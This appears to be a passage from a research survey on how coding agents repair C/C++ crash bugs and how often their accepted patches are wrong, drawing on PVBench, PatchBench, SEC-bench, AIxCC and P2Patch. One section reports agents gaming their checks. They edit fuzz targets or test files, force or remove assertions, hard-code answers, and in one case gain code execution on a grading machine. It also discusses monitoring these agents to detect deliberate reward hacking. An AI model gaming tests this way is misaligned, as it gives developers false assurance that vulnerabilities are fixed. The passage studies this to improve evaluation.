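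A patch can also silence the crash by over-allocating. When a program writes past the end of a buffer, the patch makes the buffer much larger than the data requires, without correcting the size calculation or the index. The stray write then lands inside a valid block, where AddressSanitizer does not report it.

In the image reader, over-allocation would even prevent every overflow. A row has at most 255 pixels, so the widest transparent row needs 255 × 4 = 1,020 bytes, and the patch could reserve 1,024 bytes for every row. This would waste memory on short rows and hide the mistaken assumption about transparency. If a later version of the format stored the width in two bytes, the overflow would return at 257 pixels. This may be why such patches pass even the developers' tests, which check the program's present behaviour but provide little evidence of the reason for it.

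The rate varied more between repair tools than between models. Across both models, San2Patch circumvented a check in 13.5 percent of its reviewed patches, SWE-agent in 10.6 percent and PatchAgent in 8.5 percent. Across all three tools, the rate was 10.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 9.8 percent for GPT-4.1. These are percentages of patches, and each bug could contribute up to 30, so a few bugs prone to this kind of edit could account for many of the 172.

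The figure also excludes the 1,250 patches that failed the new tests, which the researchers sorted into other categories, so it is not the share of all accepted patches that defeat a check.

Yu and colleagues found that when a tool managed to patch a failed assertion, the patch was more likely to pass the developers' new tests than patches for other kinds of bug. They take this as a sign of greater reliability. But removing or forcing an assertion is one of the two main ways in which patches passed those tests without repairing the bug. The study does not break down the 172 patches by type of bug, so it is hard to tell how much of the apparent reliability is real.

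### Changing the test instead of the program

An agent can also leave the vulnerable code alone and change something the oracle depends on. In libavc, a video library, AddressSanitizer reported a heap overflow in the decoder. PatchAgent attributed the overflow to the fuzz target and changed how the target allocated the buffers it passed to the library. The reproducer no longer caused the failure, but every other program using the library still had the vulnerable decoder. Functional tests would not detect this, because testing the library's functions doesn't require running the fuzz target.

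Human developers have made similar changes, as in the Skia commit that only altered how the program decoded the fuzzer's input. Occasionally the fuzz target is at fault because it calls the library in a way that the documentation forbids, and editing the target is then the correct repair.

If the oracle uses the agent's own copy of the project, changes to the build options, sanitizer settings or test files can also affect the verdict. In earlier trials on AIxCC bugs, Claude Code modified test files in some runs. In Gomez's experiment, agents altered the tests or the test program in 35 of the 360 runs. In an early version of *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of operational failures, an agent gained the ability to run code on the machine that graded it.

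PatchBench's prompt forbids agents to change unrelated code, including test files. A more dependable precaution is to grade the patch in a separate environment. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this for each submitted patch, so that changes to the agent's surroundings could not carry over directly. This would not have stopped the libavc patch, because the patch itself edited the fuzz target, which is part of the project's source code. Stopping it would take a rule about which files a patch may change.

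Of all these edits, changes to the sanitizer settings have the least evidence in crash repair. The studies of failed C and C++ patches report no cases. Many of these studies give the agent fixed build and replay commands, which leaves it less opportunity to change the settings.

### Telling gaming from honest failure

Yu and colleagues compare each check circumvention patch with the developers' version. This comparison can show that a patch defeats a check, but not whether the model knew this or believed that the assertion was mistaken, as assertions sometimes are. It therefore doesn't establish that the model was cheating, although they write that these patches "prioritize immediate test passage", which sounds like a statement about motive.

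Many wrong patches look like real attempts to fix the bug. In Assimp, a library that imports 3D models, a loop skipped invalid faces without advancing its counter and later overflowed a buffer. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow but gave the imported model a different layout and number of faces. Stopping the crash alone would have taken much less work.

A generated patch for the compiler project LLVM tried to detect an integer overflow with a common check, adding two signed numbers and testing whether the result had become smaller. Signed overflow is undefined behavior in C++, so a compiler may treat it as impossible and remove the check.

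Sometimes an agent patches the wrong file because of how the crash report identifies the code. The networking library Mongoose combines its source files into one large file for compilation, and directives in that file make error messages refer to the original files. Agents patched the files named in the sanitizer's report and missed the combined one.

Smaller models make more basic mistakes. *Reinforcement Building* (Lbath, Delaitre and colleagues, 2026) analysed runs of several open-weight models with a simple scaffold. In 45 percent of the Gemma-4-31B runs, the agent reached a limit before submitting a patch, mostly because it kept repeating commands. In one run it printed the same passages of code 133 times in a row and never edited a file.

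The smaller Gemma-4-E4B, working on a bug in GPAC, edited the code and then replayed the reproducer four times without rebuilding the program, so each replay tested the old version. Further edits broke the build, and the agent finished with a note that the crash persisted, which an agent trying to deceive its users would be unlikely to write. These runs failed the oracle, so they are not direct evidence about the patches that pass, but they show how much can go wrong without any intention to cheat.

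Evidence of deliberate gaming would have to show that the agent knew its edit was not a repair. The strongest evidence would be a reasoning trace in which the agent identifies the root cause, notes that its edit leaves the fault in place, and then submits the edit as a complete repair. If the agent instead describes the patch as a stopgap in its final message, the patch is still inadequate as a repair, but the agent has not hidden that.

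An agent's actions and reasoning can also show what it knew and considered, which the final patch does not. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists shortcuts together with the evidence that would reveal each one. In one example, an agent acknowledges a rule against modifying tests and then writes a new file among the tests anyway. In another, it reasons about how a marker could cause some tests to be skipped, which shows that it was thinking about how the oracle worked.

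In *Incident-Arena*, another model reads the run and grades such evidence with a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Scores from 0.3 cover questionable behaviour that mostly doesn't affect the result, such as searching for solution files. Scores from 0.85 are for a strategy meant to pass the checks in place of the intended repair. For example, an agent might intentionally substitute a temporary recovery for a lasting fix, which is close to a deliberate symptom fix. The benchmark counts an exploit as successful only if the run also earns the reward. The score doesn't measure motive directly, because the judging model decides whether the agent acted intentionally by interpreting the run.

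Gomez avoids the problem by defining reward hacking by the act alone. A run counts if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the test files, even if its solution was correct. This makes runs easy to classify and is a sensible rule for deciding whether to accept a patch. Because intent is not part of the definition, the resulting 23.6 percent does not measure how often agents cheated deliberately.

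A model might know that its patch only fixes a symptom without writing this down, so a reasoning trace with no admission is weak evidence that the model believes the patch is a real repair. A similar gap appeared when Gomez gave agents, in some conditions, a tool for reporting defective tests. The reports raised the share of runs in which the defect came to light by 10.1 percentage points over monitoring the agents' reasoning and code comments. In those additional runs, the monitor had found nothing, but the agent could describe the defect when it had somewhere to report it.

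Experiments that change the agent's instructions can resolve some of this uncertainty. When Gomez added a policy that prohibited hard-coded answers and changes to the tests, the number of runs with hard-coded answers fell from 50 to 12, and the agents solved about as many problems as before. So the agents had been able to avoid hard-coding in many runs, though they may not have regarded it as forbidden before the policy prohibited it.

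In PatchBench, the prompt told agents to target the root cause and keep the program functionally correct, but they still wrote many symptom fixes. Inability to fix the root cause explains this better than unwillingness, although the comparison is rough because the tasks and most of the models differed. A cleaner test would give agents the same crash bugs with and without a way to report that they had stopped the crash but not found its cause. If agents filed such reports instead of symptom fixes, they must often have known that their patches didn't address the cause.

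## How many accepted patches are wrong

Whether or not an agent knows that its patch is only a symptom fix, the developer who receives it sees the same thing: a program that builds, no longer crashes on the reproducer and passes its tests. The chance that such a patch is wrong anyway is the false discovery rate:

false discovery rate = accepted patches that fail a stricter check ÷ all accepted patches

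In PVBench, published in March 2026, Yu and colleagues collected 2,952 patches accepted by the basic oracle, of which 1,250 (42.3 percent) failed a stricter check. The tools made 6,270 attempts in total, including those that never passed the basic oracle, and 1,702 of them (27.1 percent) passed both checks.

### PVBench: the developers' own new tests

Yu and colleagues found their 209 bugs by searching ten years of vulnerability reports from 20 popular C and C++ projects. They kept bugs that had a reproducer, a working test suite and a new test the maintainers had written for their fix. The basic check replayed the reproducer and ran the old tests. The stricter check added the new test, which typically runs the crashing input and compares the result with what the fixed program should do.

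Three repair tools attempted every bug five times with each of two models from 2025.

| Tool | Model | Accepted patches | Failed the new tests | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 873 | 350 | 40% |
| PatchAgent | GPT-4.1 | 798 | 333 | 42% |
| San2Patch | Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 215 | 50% |
| San2Patch | GPT-4.1 | 396 | 191 | 48% |
| SWE-agent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 303 | 98 | 32% |
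| SWE-agent | GPT-4.1 | 150 | 63 | 42% |

With GPT-4.1, PatchAgent had more than five times as many accepted patches as SWE-agent, but the same proportion of them were wrong.

Whether an accepted patch passed the new test depended more on the bug than on the tool. For 65 of the 209 bugs, every accepted patch passed. For 59, at least one patch was accepted but none passed the new test, in up to 30 attempts. Another 71 had some accepted patches that passed and some that failed, and 14 had no accepted patch. Running more agents and choosing among their patches would not have helped with the 59, because there was no good patch to choose. The 42.3 percent is also less precise than a sample of 2,952 patches would suggest, because many of the patches are repeated attempts at the same bug.

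Null-pointer crashes and stack overflows had high false discovery rates. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because a model can add the standard repairs, a null check and a bounds check, without finding the cause. Patches for use-after-free bugs, heap overflows and integer overflows were more reliable. Null-pointer crashes made up 52 of the 209 bugs, so a benchmark with fewer of them might have a lower overall false discovery rate.

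Of the 1,250 patches, 680 violated the program's specification and 515 edited a different function from the one the developers changed, both kinds of failure described earlier. The other 55 failed because of poor coding practice.

The new tests also let through 172 patches that, as described earlier, defeated a check instead of repairing the bug. Adding those brings the total to 1,422 wrong patches, or 48.2 percent. The other 1,530 worked, although 208 were harder to understand than the developers' fix and 56 were slower. One of the slower patches, in CPython, cleared every field of a new object so that none would be uninitialised when the clean-up code ran. The developers' fix recorded how many fields the program had filled.

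The choice of projects may raise the rate. PHP, CPython, LLVM and the JavaScript engine V8 supply 126 of the 209 bugs. All four implement programming languages, whose specifications often say exactly what should happen with strange input, as with PHP's `range` function. A simple file parser has fewer such rules for a patch to break.

### SEC-bench: from 34 to 97 percent

PVBench's bugs have public fixes, so a model may have seen some of them in training. Shen and colleagues examined this problem on SEC-bench. When SEC-bench appeared in 2025, the best agent its developers tested patched 34 percent of the bugs. In 2026, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol produced passing patches for 97.3 percent of them, on a budget of $5 per bug.

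Much of that rise is real progress. Agents can now nearly always navigate a large C project, write code that compiles and stop a given crash. It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from the models, because the agents also changed and the bugs may have too. Shen and colleagues used 300 SEC-bench bugs, while the ContraFix trial used 200.

SEC-bench checks a patch against a single reproducer, which is how the mruby guard described earlier passed. Codex's 97 percent score therefore does not mean that it repaired 97 percent of the bugs. A score this close to the maximum also makes it hard to distinguish one strong agent from another.

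Nor does it predict how well an agent would do on a bug with no published fix. For a bug in OpenEXR, an image library, Codex added the same check in the same place as the developers had, with a slightly different error message. To count such near copies, Shen and colleagues devised a similarity score called DiffBLEU:

DiffBLEU = 0.3*B* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

*B* is the overlap between short runs of code tokens in the two patches, and *K* is the same overlap with more weight on keywords such as `if`. *S* measures how well the syntax of the surrounding control flow matches, and *D* does the same for the flow of data between variables. Comments and message wording don't affect the score, and an added line counts as different from a removed one.

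Patches that score above 0.75 count as near copies. Three researchers tested this threshold by labelling 100 patches by hand. By majority vote, they judged every patch above the threshold to be a near copy, as well as 1.1 percent of those below it.

| Model | Near copies from the model alone | Near copies from an agent using it | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
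| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |

The averages of 25 and 11 percent mentioned earlier come from these figures. Part of the gap may come from testing rather than memory. The agents could compile and test patches until the crash stopped, which the model alone could not do, so more of the agents' patches worked, and two working patches for a simple bug often look alike.

A near copy of the developers' fix is likely to be correct. If models have memorized fixes, a benchmark of old bugs may understate the false discovery rate, because on a new bug the agent would have to work out the fix itself.

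### PatchBench: old bugs in altered code

PatchBench makes it harder to reuse a remembered patch. Shen and colleagues began with ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities from open-source C and C++ projects, and prepared each task as follows:

1. Select a bug that the developers fixed outside the crash stack, and apply the limit on stack overlap described earlier.
2. Reverse the developers' patch to obtain an edit that puts the bug back.
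3. Find the newest version of the project in which that edit still applies and the reproducer still causes the same error.
4. Rewrite the code around the fix without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables, reordering blocks or moving a condition into a new function.
5. Inspect the developers' fix by hand. Discard the bug if the fix misses the root cause, and otherwise remove any unrelated changes.
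6. Keep the bug only if a fuzzer can run on it and the project has usable tests.

Suppose the image reader's developers had fixed `new_row` years ago. Step 3 would restore the faulty `img->width * 3` in the latest version, and step 4 might rename `has_alpha` and move the size calculation elsewhere, so the old patch would no longer apply. An agent might still remember that a transparent pixel takes 4 bytes and adapt the fix. The method therefore prevents copying but does not rule out every use of what the agent remembers.

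The resulting benchmark, PatchBench, has 213 tasks from 32 projects. Near copies of the developers' fixes almost disappeared, at 0.0 percent for Codex, 1.4 percent for Claude Code and 0.9 percent for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. About 40 percent of the patches scored zero because they edited different places from the reference fix. But PatchBench also selects bugs whose fix is far from the crash, where an agent is less likely to arrive at the developers' edit, whether from memory or by working it out. Running the agents on the same bugs before and after the alterations would show how much memory had helped.

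Eleven combinations of agent and model attempted all 213 tasks. On average, they stopped the original crash in 83.1 percent of the tasks but solved 45.3 percent under the stricter check described earlier. About 45 percent of the patches that stopped the crash were therefore wrong. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

OpenHands ran with six models, which allows a comparison between newer and older models in the same scaffold.

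| Model in OpenHands | Stops the original crash | Solves the task | Wrong among patches that stop the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43% |

In each family, the newer model has a lower error rate, though the difference is small for Gemini. Judging patches only by replaying the reproducer would have hidden most of OpenAI's improvement, because GPT-5 already stopped 96 percent of the crashes. GPT-5.6 Sol raised that rate by less than two percentage points but raised the share of tasks solved by nearly sixteen. Replay can also misrank agents. GPT-5 stopped far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solved slightly fewer tasks.

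Half of Codex's wrong patches were incomplete guards near the reported error. So were 47 of the 87 wrong patches from Claude Code that stopped the crash, and 39 of the 72 from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

A manual review of the patches that passed the stricter check found that 7.1 percent of Codex's and 6.8 percent of Atlantis's left part of the root cause unfixed.

These rates are probably too high for ordinary crashes, because PatchBench excludes bugs whose fix is on the crash stack, and most fixes in SEC-bench are on it.

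### Expert review in the AI Cyber Challenge

Two of the largest expert reviews concern patches for the 63 vulnerabilities that the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted for its final. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes patches in a loop. They chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its training data ended before the competition. Each agent ran three times per vulnerability, starting with the crashing inputs and sanitizer reports. Two experts then reviewed the patches that had passed the build, the replay of the crashing inputs and the functional tests.

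The researchers judged 20 of 53 Claude Code patches (37.7 percent) and 26 of 57 MultiRetrieval patches (45.6 percent) semantically wrong. The remaining 33 and 31 match the numbers of vulnerabilities they list as correctly patched by each agent, so the totals of 53 and 57 seem to count vulnerabilities, with the three runs combined. If one correct patch was enough for a vulnerability to count as fixed, the error rate for individual patches would be higher.

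The review took a person-week for each agent. Generating the patches had cost about $120 with Claude Code and $222 with MultiRetrieval.

The competition's results provide a second set of figures. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists the correct patches from all seven finalists, and Zhang, Park and colleagues give the number of patches the organisers used to calculate each team's accuracy.

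| System | Patches counted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 37 | 31 | 16% |
| Buttercup | 24 | 19 | 21% |
| RoboDuck | 63 | 20 | 68% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 77% |
| Artiphishell | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| BugBuster | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 67% |

The high error rates for RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain come mostly from bursts of bad submissions on one or two challenges. Both systems also submitted some patches without a crashing input to replay, so their rates are weak evidence of how often a wrong patch passes a replay. Artiphishell's perfect score covers only 11 patches, and each had to pass five minutes of fuzzing.

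By its developers' count, Atlantis submitted 48 patches, of which 42 passed the functional tests and 6 failed. The organisers awarded points for 31. Since 31 patches were correct and 6 were wrong, the other 11 were apparently duplicates, such as second patches for bugs that the system had already fixed. The organisers' accuracy figure leaves out duplicates. Counting these 11 as wrong would give an error rate of 26 percent among the 42 accepted patches, which is probably too high.

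The organisers did not tell the team which patches had scored. The six wrong patches may be the six that failed the functional tests, in which case none of the 42 accepted patches was wrong. If all six had passed those tests, 6 of the 42 accepted patches, or 14 percent, would be wrong. The 16 percent figure is not quite a false discovery rate, because some of the 37 counted patches may never have passed the basic oracle.

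Zhang, Park and colleagues observe that the more accurate finalists replayed several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program or asked a model to criticise the patch. Those checks probably helped, but nobody ran the same system with and without each one. The finalists also decided which patches to submit, and they patched different subsets of the vulnerabilities than the two agents in the trial did.

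### Why the rates differ

| Trial | Models | Test for acceptance | Judged by | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, PVBench | GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Replay, existing tests | Developers' new tests | 42% |
| Shen and colleagues, PatchBench | Six, up to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | Replay | Related crashes, output on benign inputs, tests | 45% |
| Zhang, Park and colleagues, Claude Code | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Replay, functional tests | Two experts | 38% |
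| The same, MultiRetrieval | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Replay, functional tests | Two experts | 46% |
| Finalists Atlantis and Buttercup | Several | Each system's own checks | Competition organisers | 16%, 21% |

Four of the rates are close together, but partly by luck. PatchBench evaluates newer models than PVBench, which should lower its rate, but it also has harder bugs and a weaker test for acceptance, which should raise it.

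The share of accepted patches that are wrong depends on the acceptance test, because each added check removes some wrong patches before the count begins. Two human reviews described earlier fit this pattern. Reviewers rejected 55 percent of the CodeRover-S patches they inspected, which had passed only the build and the replay. In the Kumushi trial, where patches also had to pass the project's tests and stop the crashes found by fuzzing, raters rejected 22 percent of Codex's patches. The bugs and models also differed, so the checks can't account for the whole gap.

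The rate also depends on how the agent behaves when it cannot repair a bug. Let *c* be the share of bugs that the agent repairs correctly, and *a* the share of the remaining bugs for which it still produces an accepted patch. If the oracle accepts every correct patch, then:

false discovery rate = *a*(1 − *c*) ÷ (*c* + *a*(1 − *c*))

On PatchBench, Codex solved 126 of the 213 tasks, so *c* is 0.59. It stopped the original crash in 81 of the other 87, so *a* is 0.93 and the false discovery rate is 39 percent. RoboDuck solved 63 tasks and stopped the crash in 36 of the other 150, where it often produced no patch. Its *c* is 0.30, its *a* is 0.24, and its false discovery rate is 36 percent, the lowest of the eleven. A developer who sees only accepted patches would find RoboDuck slightly more trustworthy, although Codex repaired twice as many bugs.

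When Codex failed to repair a bug, it still stopped the crash 93 percent of the time, so replaying the crash gives a developer little evidence about whether a strong agent's patch is correct.

The choice of bugs and instructions can change the results just as much. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) covers 6,080 patches for six recent vulnerabilities, three of them in C or C++ projects. 1Password chose bugs that needed changes in several places to fix completely, and gave the models a mixture of correct and incorrect information about the cause and the repair. ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced clean fixes in 26.0 percent of cases. In another 20.1 percent, they fixed the vulnerability but changed unrelated behaviour, and in 53.9 percent they left it open, introduced a new one or did both.

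The share of clean fixes rose to 31 percent when the agents were given only correct information and fell to 15 percent when they were given incorrect information. The 53.9 percent covers attempted patches, not just those that passed a replay, so it is not a false discovery rate. 1Password does not say in its summary whether it ran the patches to judge them. The study covers only six bugs, with wide variation among them, so it is better evidence that misleading guidance hurts than of how often agents fail in general.

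### What the rates leave out

All of these rates count wrong patches equally, whether they leave a server open to attack or return the wrong error message. A project under attack might accept the second kind as a temporary fix.

Most of the patches never reached a maintainer. A reviewer who knows the code might reject many of the crash-site guards in these studies, which could bring the false discovery rate far below 40 percent, but none of the studies measured the rate after such a review.

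There is no human baseline either. The benchmarks compare an agent's patch with the fix developers finally adopted, which may have gone through several drafts and a review. Some of those fixes were wrong too, like the Skia commit described earlier. To learn whether agents are less reliable than programmers, researchers would have to give both the same crash reports and apply the same checks to their first patches.

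## Testing a patch with more crashing inputs

Replaying more inputs that trigger the same fault can catch more wrong patches. In the image reader, a transparent row of 12 pixels is such a crash variant, because the program reserves 36 bytes for it and writes 48. With the patch that rejects width 10, the program still crashes on this file, so the oracle can reject the patch.

The 12-pixel row does not expose the other two wrong patches. One patch deletes the `memcpy`, so nothing can overflow, and the other stops copying at the end of the buffer, so it writes 36 bytes into a 36-byte buffer. Both patched programs would crash if the fuzz target drew the row at 4 bytes per pixel, but it never does. A crash variant can therefore miss a wrong patch because the fuzz target stops before reaching the code that would crash.

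Extra crashing inputs also can't catch a patch that rejects too much, because a patch that rejected every image would pass all of these replays. As calculated earlier, 2²⁵⁵ width-rejecting patches pass the replay of the original file. Replaying transparent rows of 33 other widths would reduce that to 2²²², but every remaining patch would reject at least 34 widths that the program should read.

### Variants made before the repair

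For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues collected crash variants by fuzzing each vulnerable program twice, for ten minutes each time. The first run used ConcFuzz, a directed fuzzer that concentrates on one part of a program. It starts from the reproducer, follows the same path through the code up to some branch, and then diverges. The second run used the ordinary fuzzer that OSS-Fuzz runs on the project.

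An ordinary fuzzer may stop immediately if its only starting file crashes the program. Shen and colleagues therefore first altered the reproducer while running the developers' fixed version, and kept up to ten of the resulting files as a starting corpus. They also set the fuzzer to continue after each crash, so one run could collect many crashing inputs.

The directed run found a median of 33 new variants per bug, compared with 4 for the ordinary run. An ordinary fuzzer is designed to reach new code, so it tends not to keep returning to a known bug.

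Some of the crashes came from other bugs. To remove them, Shen and colleagues ran each input on a program with a correct reference patch *r*. They kept this set:

*X* = the inputs that cause the reported crash in *P* but not in *P*ᵣ.

A patch *p* passes if *P*ₚ runs every input in *X* without a sanitizer error. *X* includes the original reproducer, so this check is at least as strict as replaying the reproducer alone.

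| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops every variant too | Share of crash-stopping patches that the variants caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 16% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 17% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 23% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 23% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 14% |

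On average across the eleven agents, about a fifth of the patches that stopped the original crash failed on the variants. These made up a little under half of the patches that PatchBench eventually classed as wrong. The rest of the wrong patches failed only its checks of normal behaviour.

More fuzzing does not necessarily rule out a larger share of patches. Wang and colleagues fuzzed for 12 hours per bug, 36 times as long as the two PatchBench runs together. Among patches that had passed the replay and the project's tests, the resulting variants ruled out 21 of 174 from Codex (12 percent) and 26 of 154 from PatchAgent (17 percent). The bugs in PatchBench are harder to locate, so the two trials don't show how much the extra hours helped.

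A developer with a new bug has no reference patch, so they need another way to decide which crashes belong to that bug. Repair systems usually compare crash stacks, but these can mislead. In AIxCC, the organisers planted five separate buffer overflows in one JSON-parsing function of shadowsocks. They differed only in line numbers, and some systems merged them into one bug. A system that merges separate bugs may reject a correct patch because it doesn't stop a crash caused by a different bug. If it splits one bug into several, it may miss evidence that the first patch was incomplete.

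### Several reproducers and fuzzing after the patch

The AIxCC systems collected reproducers as their fuzzers ran. Atlantis, Buttercup and Artiphishell checked each new reproducer against existing patches as soon as it arrived, while BugBuster ran this check every hour. If the patched program still crashed, either the patch was incomplete or the fuzzer had found another bug.

Zhang, Park and colleagues report that in the final, the organisers tested each patch against the reproducers from all seven teams. A patch could therefore fail on an input that its own system had never found, which made the organisers' test a better measure of the patch than the system's own replays.

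Replaying every known input before submission did not guarantee good patches. Atlantis and RoboDuck both did this, but RoboDuck's patches were wrong far more often, mainly because it submitted bad patches in bursts.

A replay can also miss a crash that is still there. One planted bug in systemd crashed the program only on the second execution of the same input. The organisers ran each reproducer 100 times by default, but some systems ran each one only once and discarded valid reproducers. For this bug, a patch that changed nothing would also have passed a single run. Another bug, in the video decoder dav1d, was a signed integer overflow that only UBSan reports.

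FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell also fuzzed the patched program, which can find crashes in code that the patch added or made reachable. Artiphishell fuzzed for five minutes, and none of its 11 patches were wrong.

Zhang, Park and colleagues suggest that Artiphishell's perfect score came partly from its strict filtering, which included the fuzzing, and partly from the particular bugs it patched. Artiphishell also waited at least an hour before submitting, which left time for more reproducers to arrive. Luck may also explain the score, since even if 16 percent of its patches were wrong, as with Atlantis, it would have about a one-in-seven chance of getting 11 right in a row. No one has run Artiphishell without the fuzzing step to see whether its accuracy falls.

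### P2Patch: attacking each patch

A fuzzer changes inputs without analyzing what the patch does. *P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a second agent that reads the patch and looks for a way around it.

In the trial, P2Patch started without a crashing input. It received a description of the vulnerability, with the type of weakness, the relevant code locations and a suspected path from an attacker's input to the dangerous operation. The attacking agent first had to turn this description into a working exploit, consisting of an input or small test program and the command that runs it. This approach also allows P2Patch to handle faults that don't cause a crash, such as writing a file outside the permitted directory.

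Let *E* be the set of exploits that the patch must block. The loop, slightly simplified, is:

1. The attacker writes an exploit *e*₀ for the vulnerable program. If three attempts fail, stop without a patch. Otherwise put *e*₀ in *E*.
2. The patcher edits the program until *e*₀ no longer works, with at most two corrections.
3. The attacker studies the patched program and its changes, and looks for a different exploit of the same vulnerability. If it proposes none, or the proposed exploit does not work, go to step 6.
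4. Add the new exploit to *E* permanently.
5. The patcher edits the program until both the new exploit and *e*₀ fail, again with at most two corrections. Return to step 3, for up to four rounds of attack.
6. Replay the later exploits in *E*. If any still works, reject the patch.
7. Check that *e*₀ still fails and run the project's regression tests. The patcher may correct a failure within the same limit. Accept the patch if both checks pass.

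A controlling program runs every exploit, so neither agent can declare success. It returns "reproduced" if the exploit works, "blocked" if the exploit runs but has no harmful effect, and "inconclusive" if a timeout, failed build or missing test program prevents a result. A patch gets no credit for an inconclusive result. In the image reader, an edit that broke the fuzz target would also stop the crash, but P2Patch would not count the exploit as blocked.

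The controlling program also reverses any change the attacker makes to the program being patched or the patcher makes to the exploits. Otherwise the attacker could add a new weakness to exploit, and the patcher could pass by deleting the exploits.

The published algorithm has two weak points. In step 3, an inconclusive attack ends the search just as a failed one does, so a mistake in the attacker's test program can leave a patch less thoroughly tested. Step 7 replays only *e*₀ after an edit made to satisfy the regression tests, so the edit could make a later exploit work again without anyone noticing.

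### Bypasses and held-out exploits

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested P2Patch on 101 known vulnerabilities, 60 in Java programs and 41 in C or C++. Both agents used Claude Haiku 4.5. In 41 runs, the attacker bypassed a patch that had blocked the first exploit, finding 68 bypasses in total. Some may have closely resembled earlier exploits, since the system rejected repeated commands but did not check whether a new attack took a different route. Iranmanesh and colleagues therefore treat 41 percent as an upper limit on the share of runs with a distinct bypass.

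Bypasses were less common in C and C++ than in Java. In the results for individual programs, the attacker found a bypass in 12 of the 41 C and C++ runs (29 percent) and 29 of the 60 Java runs (48 percent). The Java vulnerabilities include many unsafe file paths and injected commands, which an attacker can often write in several ways.

The researchers wrote a separate set of exploits by hand to judge the final patches, and hid them from both agents. The set included 324 exploits that worked on the vulnerable program but failed after the official fix. It also included 66 exploits, covering 40 of the vulnerabilities, that still worked after the official fix.

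One official fix of this kind, in the Java library plexus-utils, checked that the path of each file extracted from an archive began with the path of the target directory. For a target of `/tmp/x/target`, the check rejects most outside paths but accepts `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`, which begins with the same characters. The developers corrected it more than nine years later.

The next table gives the average share of held-out exploits that a patch blocked. A system scored zero when it produced no accepted patch. The baseline was a single attempt by the same coding agent, given the vulnerability description but no exploit.

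| Held-out exploits | Vulnerabilities | Single attempt | With the first exploit only | Full P2Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked by the official fix | All 101 | 78.1% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Blocked by the official fix | 41 in C or C++ | 85.7% | Not reported | 91.3% |
| Not blocked by the official fix | 40 | 42.1% | 47.1% | 62.5% |
| Not blocked by the official fix | 12 in C or C++ | 25.0% | Not reported | 58.3% |

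The improvement came from a minority of the vulnerabilities. On exploits that the official fix blocks, P2Patch did better than the single attempt for 17 vulnerabilities, worse for 3 and the same for 81. In C and C++, it did better for 7 and worse for 1, a division by zero in libtiff. The single attempt had blocked both held-out exploits for that bug, but P2Patch wrote no patch because it never produced a working exploit. A repair agent that starts with a reproducer from a fuzzer would avoid this failure.

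Most of the measured gain came from the repeated attacks. The first exploit raised coverage by 2.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.29). The attacks added another 3.8 points (p = 0.002) and did not lower the score for any vulnerability. The first two rounds of attacks produced nearly all of that 3.8-point gain, and the fourth added nothing.

P2Patch cost an average of $2.09 per vulnerability, against $0.45 for a single attempt, and its median run took 26 minutes. The cost excludes the labour of two reviewers who inspected each patch before it counted as accepted. They looked for problems such as unintended changes in behaviour and weakened security checks, and rejected one patch generated with Haiku and 26 generated with GPT-5.6-luna.

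The held-out exploits also revealed failures that a single replay missed in another system, LoopRepair, which uses traces of a crashing input to find places to edit. In the same trial, LoopRepair produced patches for 30 of 40 C and C++ vulnerabilities. All 30 passed its own replay, but only 10 blocked every held-out exploit that the official fix blocks. P2Patch did much better on the vulnerabilities both systems attempted, but so did a single attempt by the general-purpose agent. P2Patch's advantage over LoopRepair therefore can't all come from the attacking agent.

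### Using one input for both repair and judgement

P2Patch gives the patcher an exploit and requires the final patch to block it. Every accepted patch therefore passes a replay of that exploit, whether or not it repairs the fault, so passing no longer helps distinguish good patches from bad ones. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this the oracle-reuse problem. A basic repair agent has the same problem because it uses one reproducer both to write the patch and to approve it.

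Retries make the problem worse. Suppose a check catches 80 percent of wrong patches, and an agent cannot find the correct repair. A single wrong patch has a 20 percent chance of passing. If the agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

The check still catches 80 percent of individual wrong patches, but the developer gets a wrong patch in 89 percent of such cases. This figure assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. Agents often repeat similar edits, which lowers the chance that the developer gets a wrong patch, but they also use the failed inputs to choose the next edit, which can raise it.

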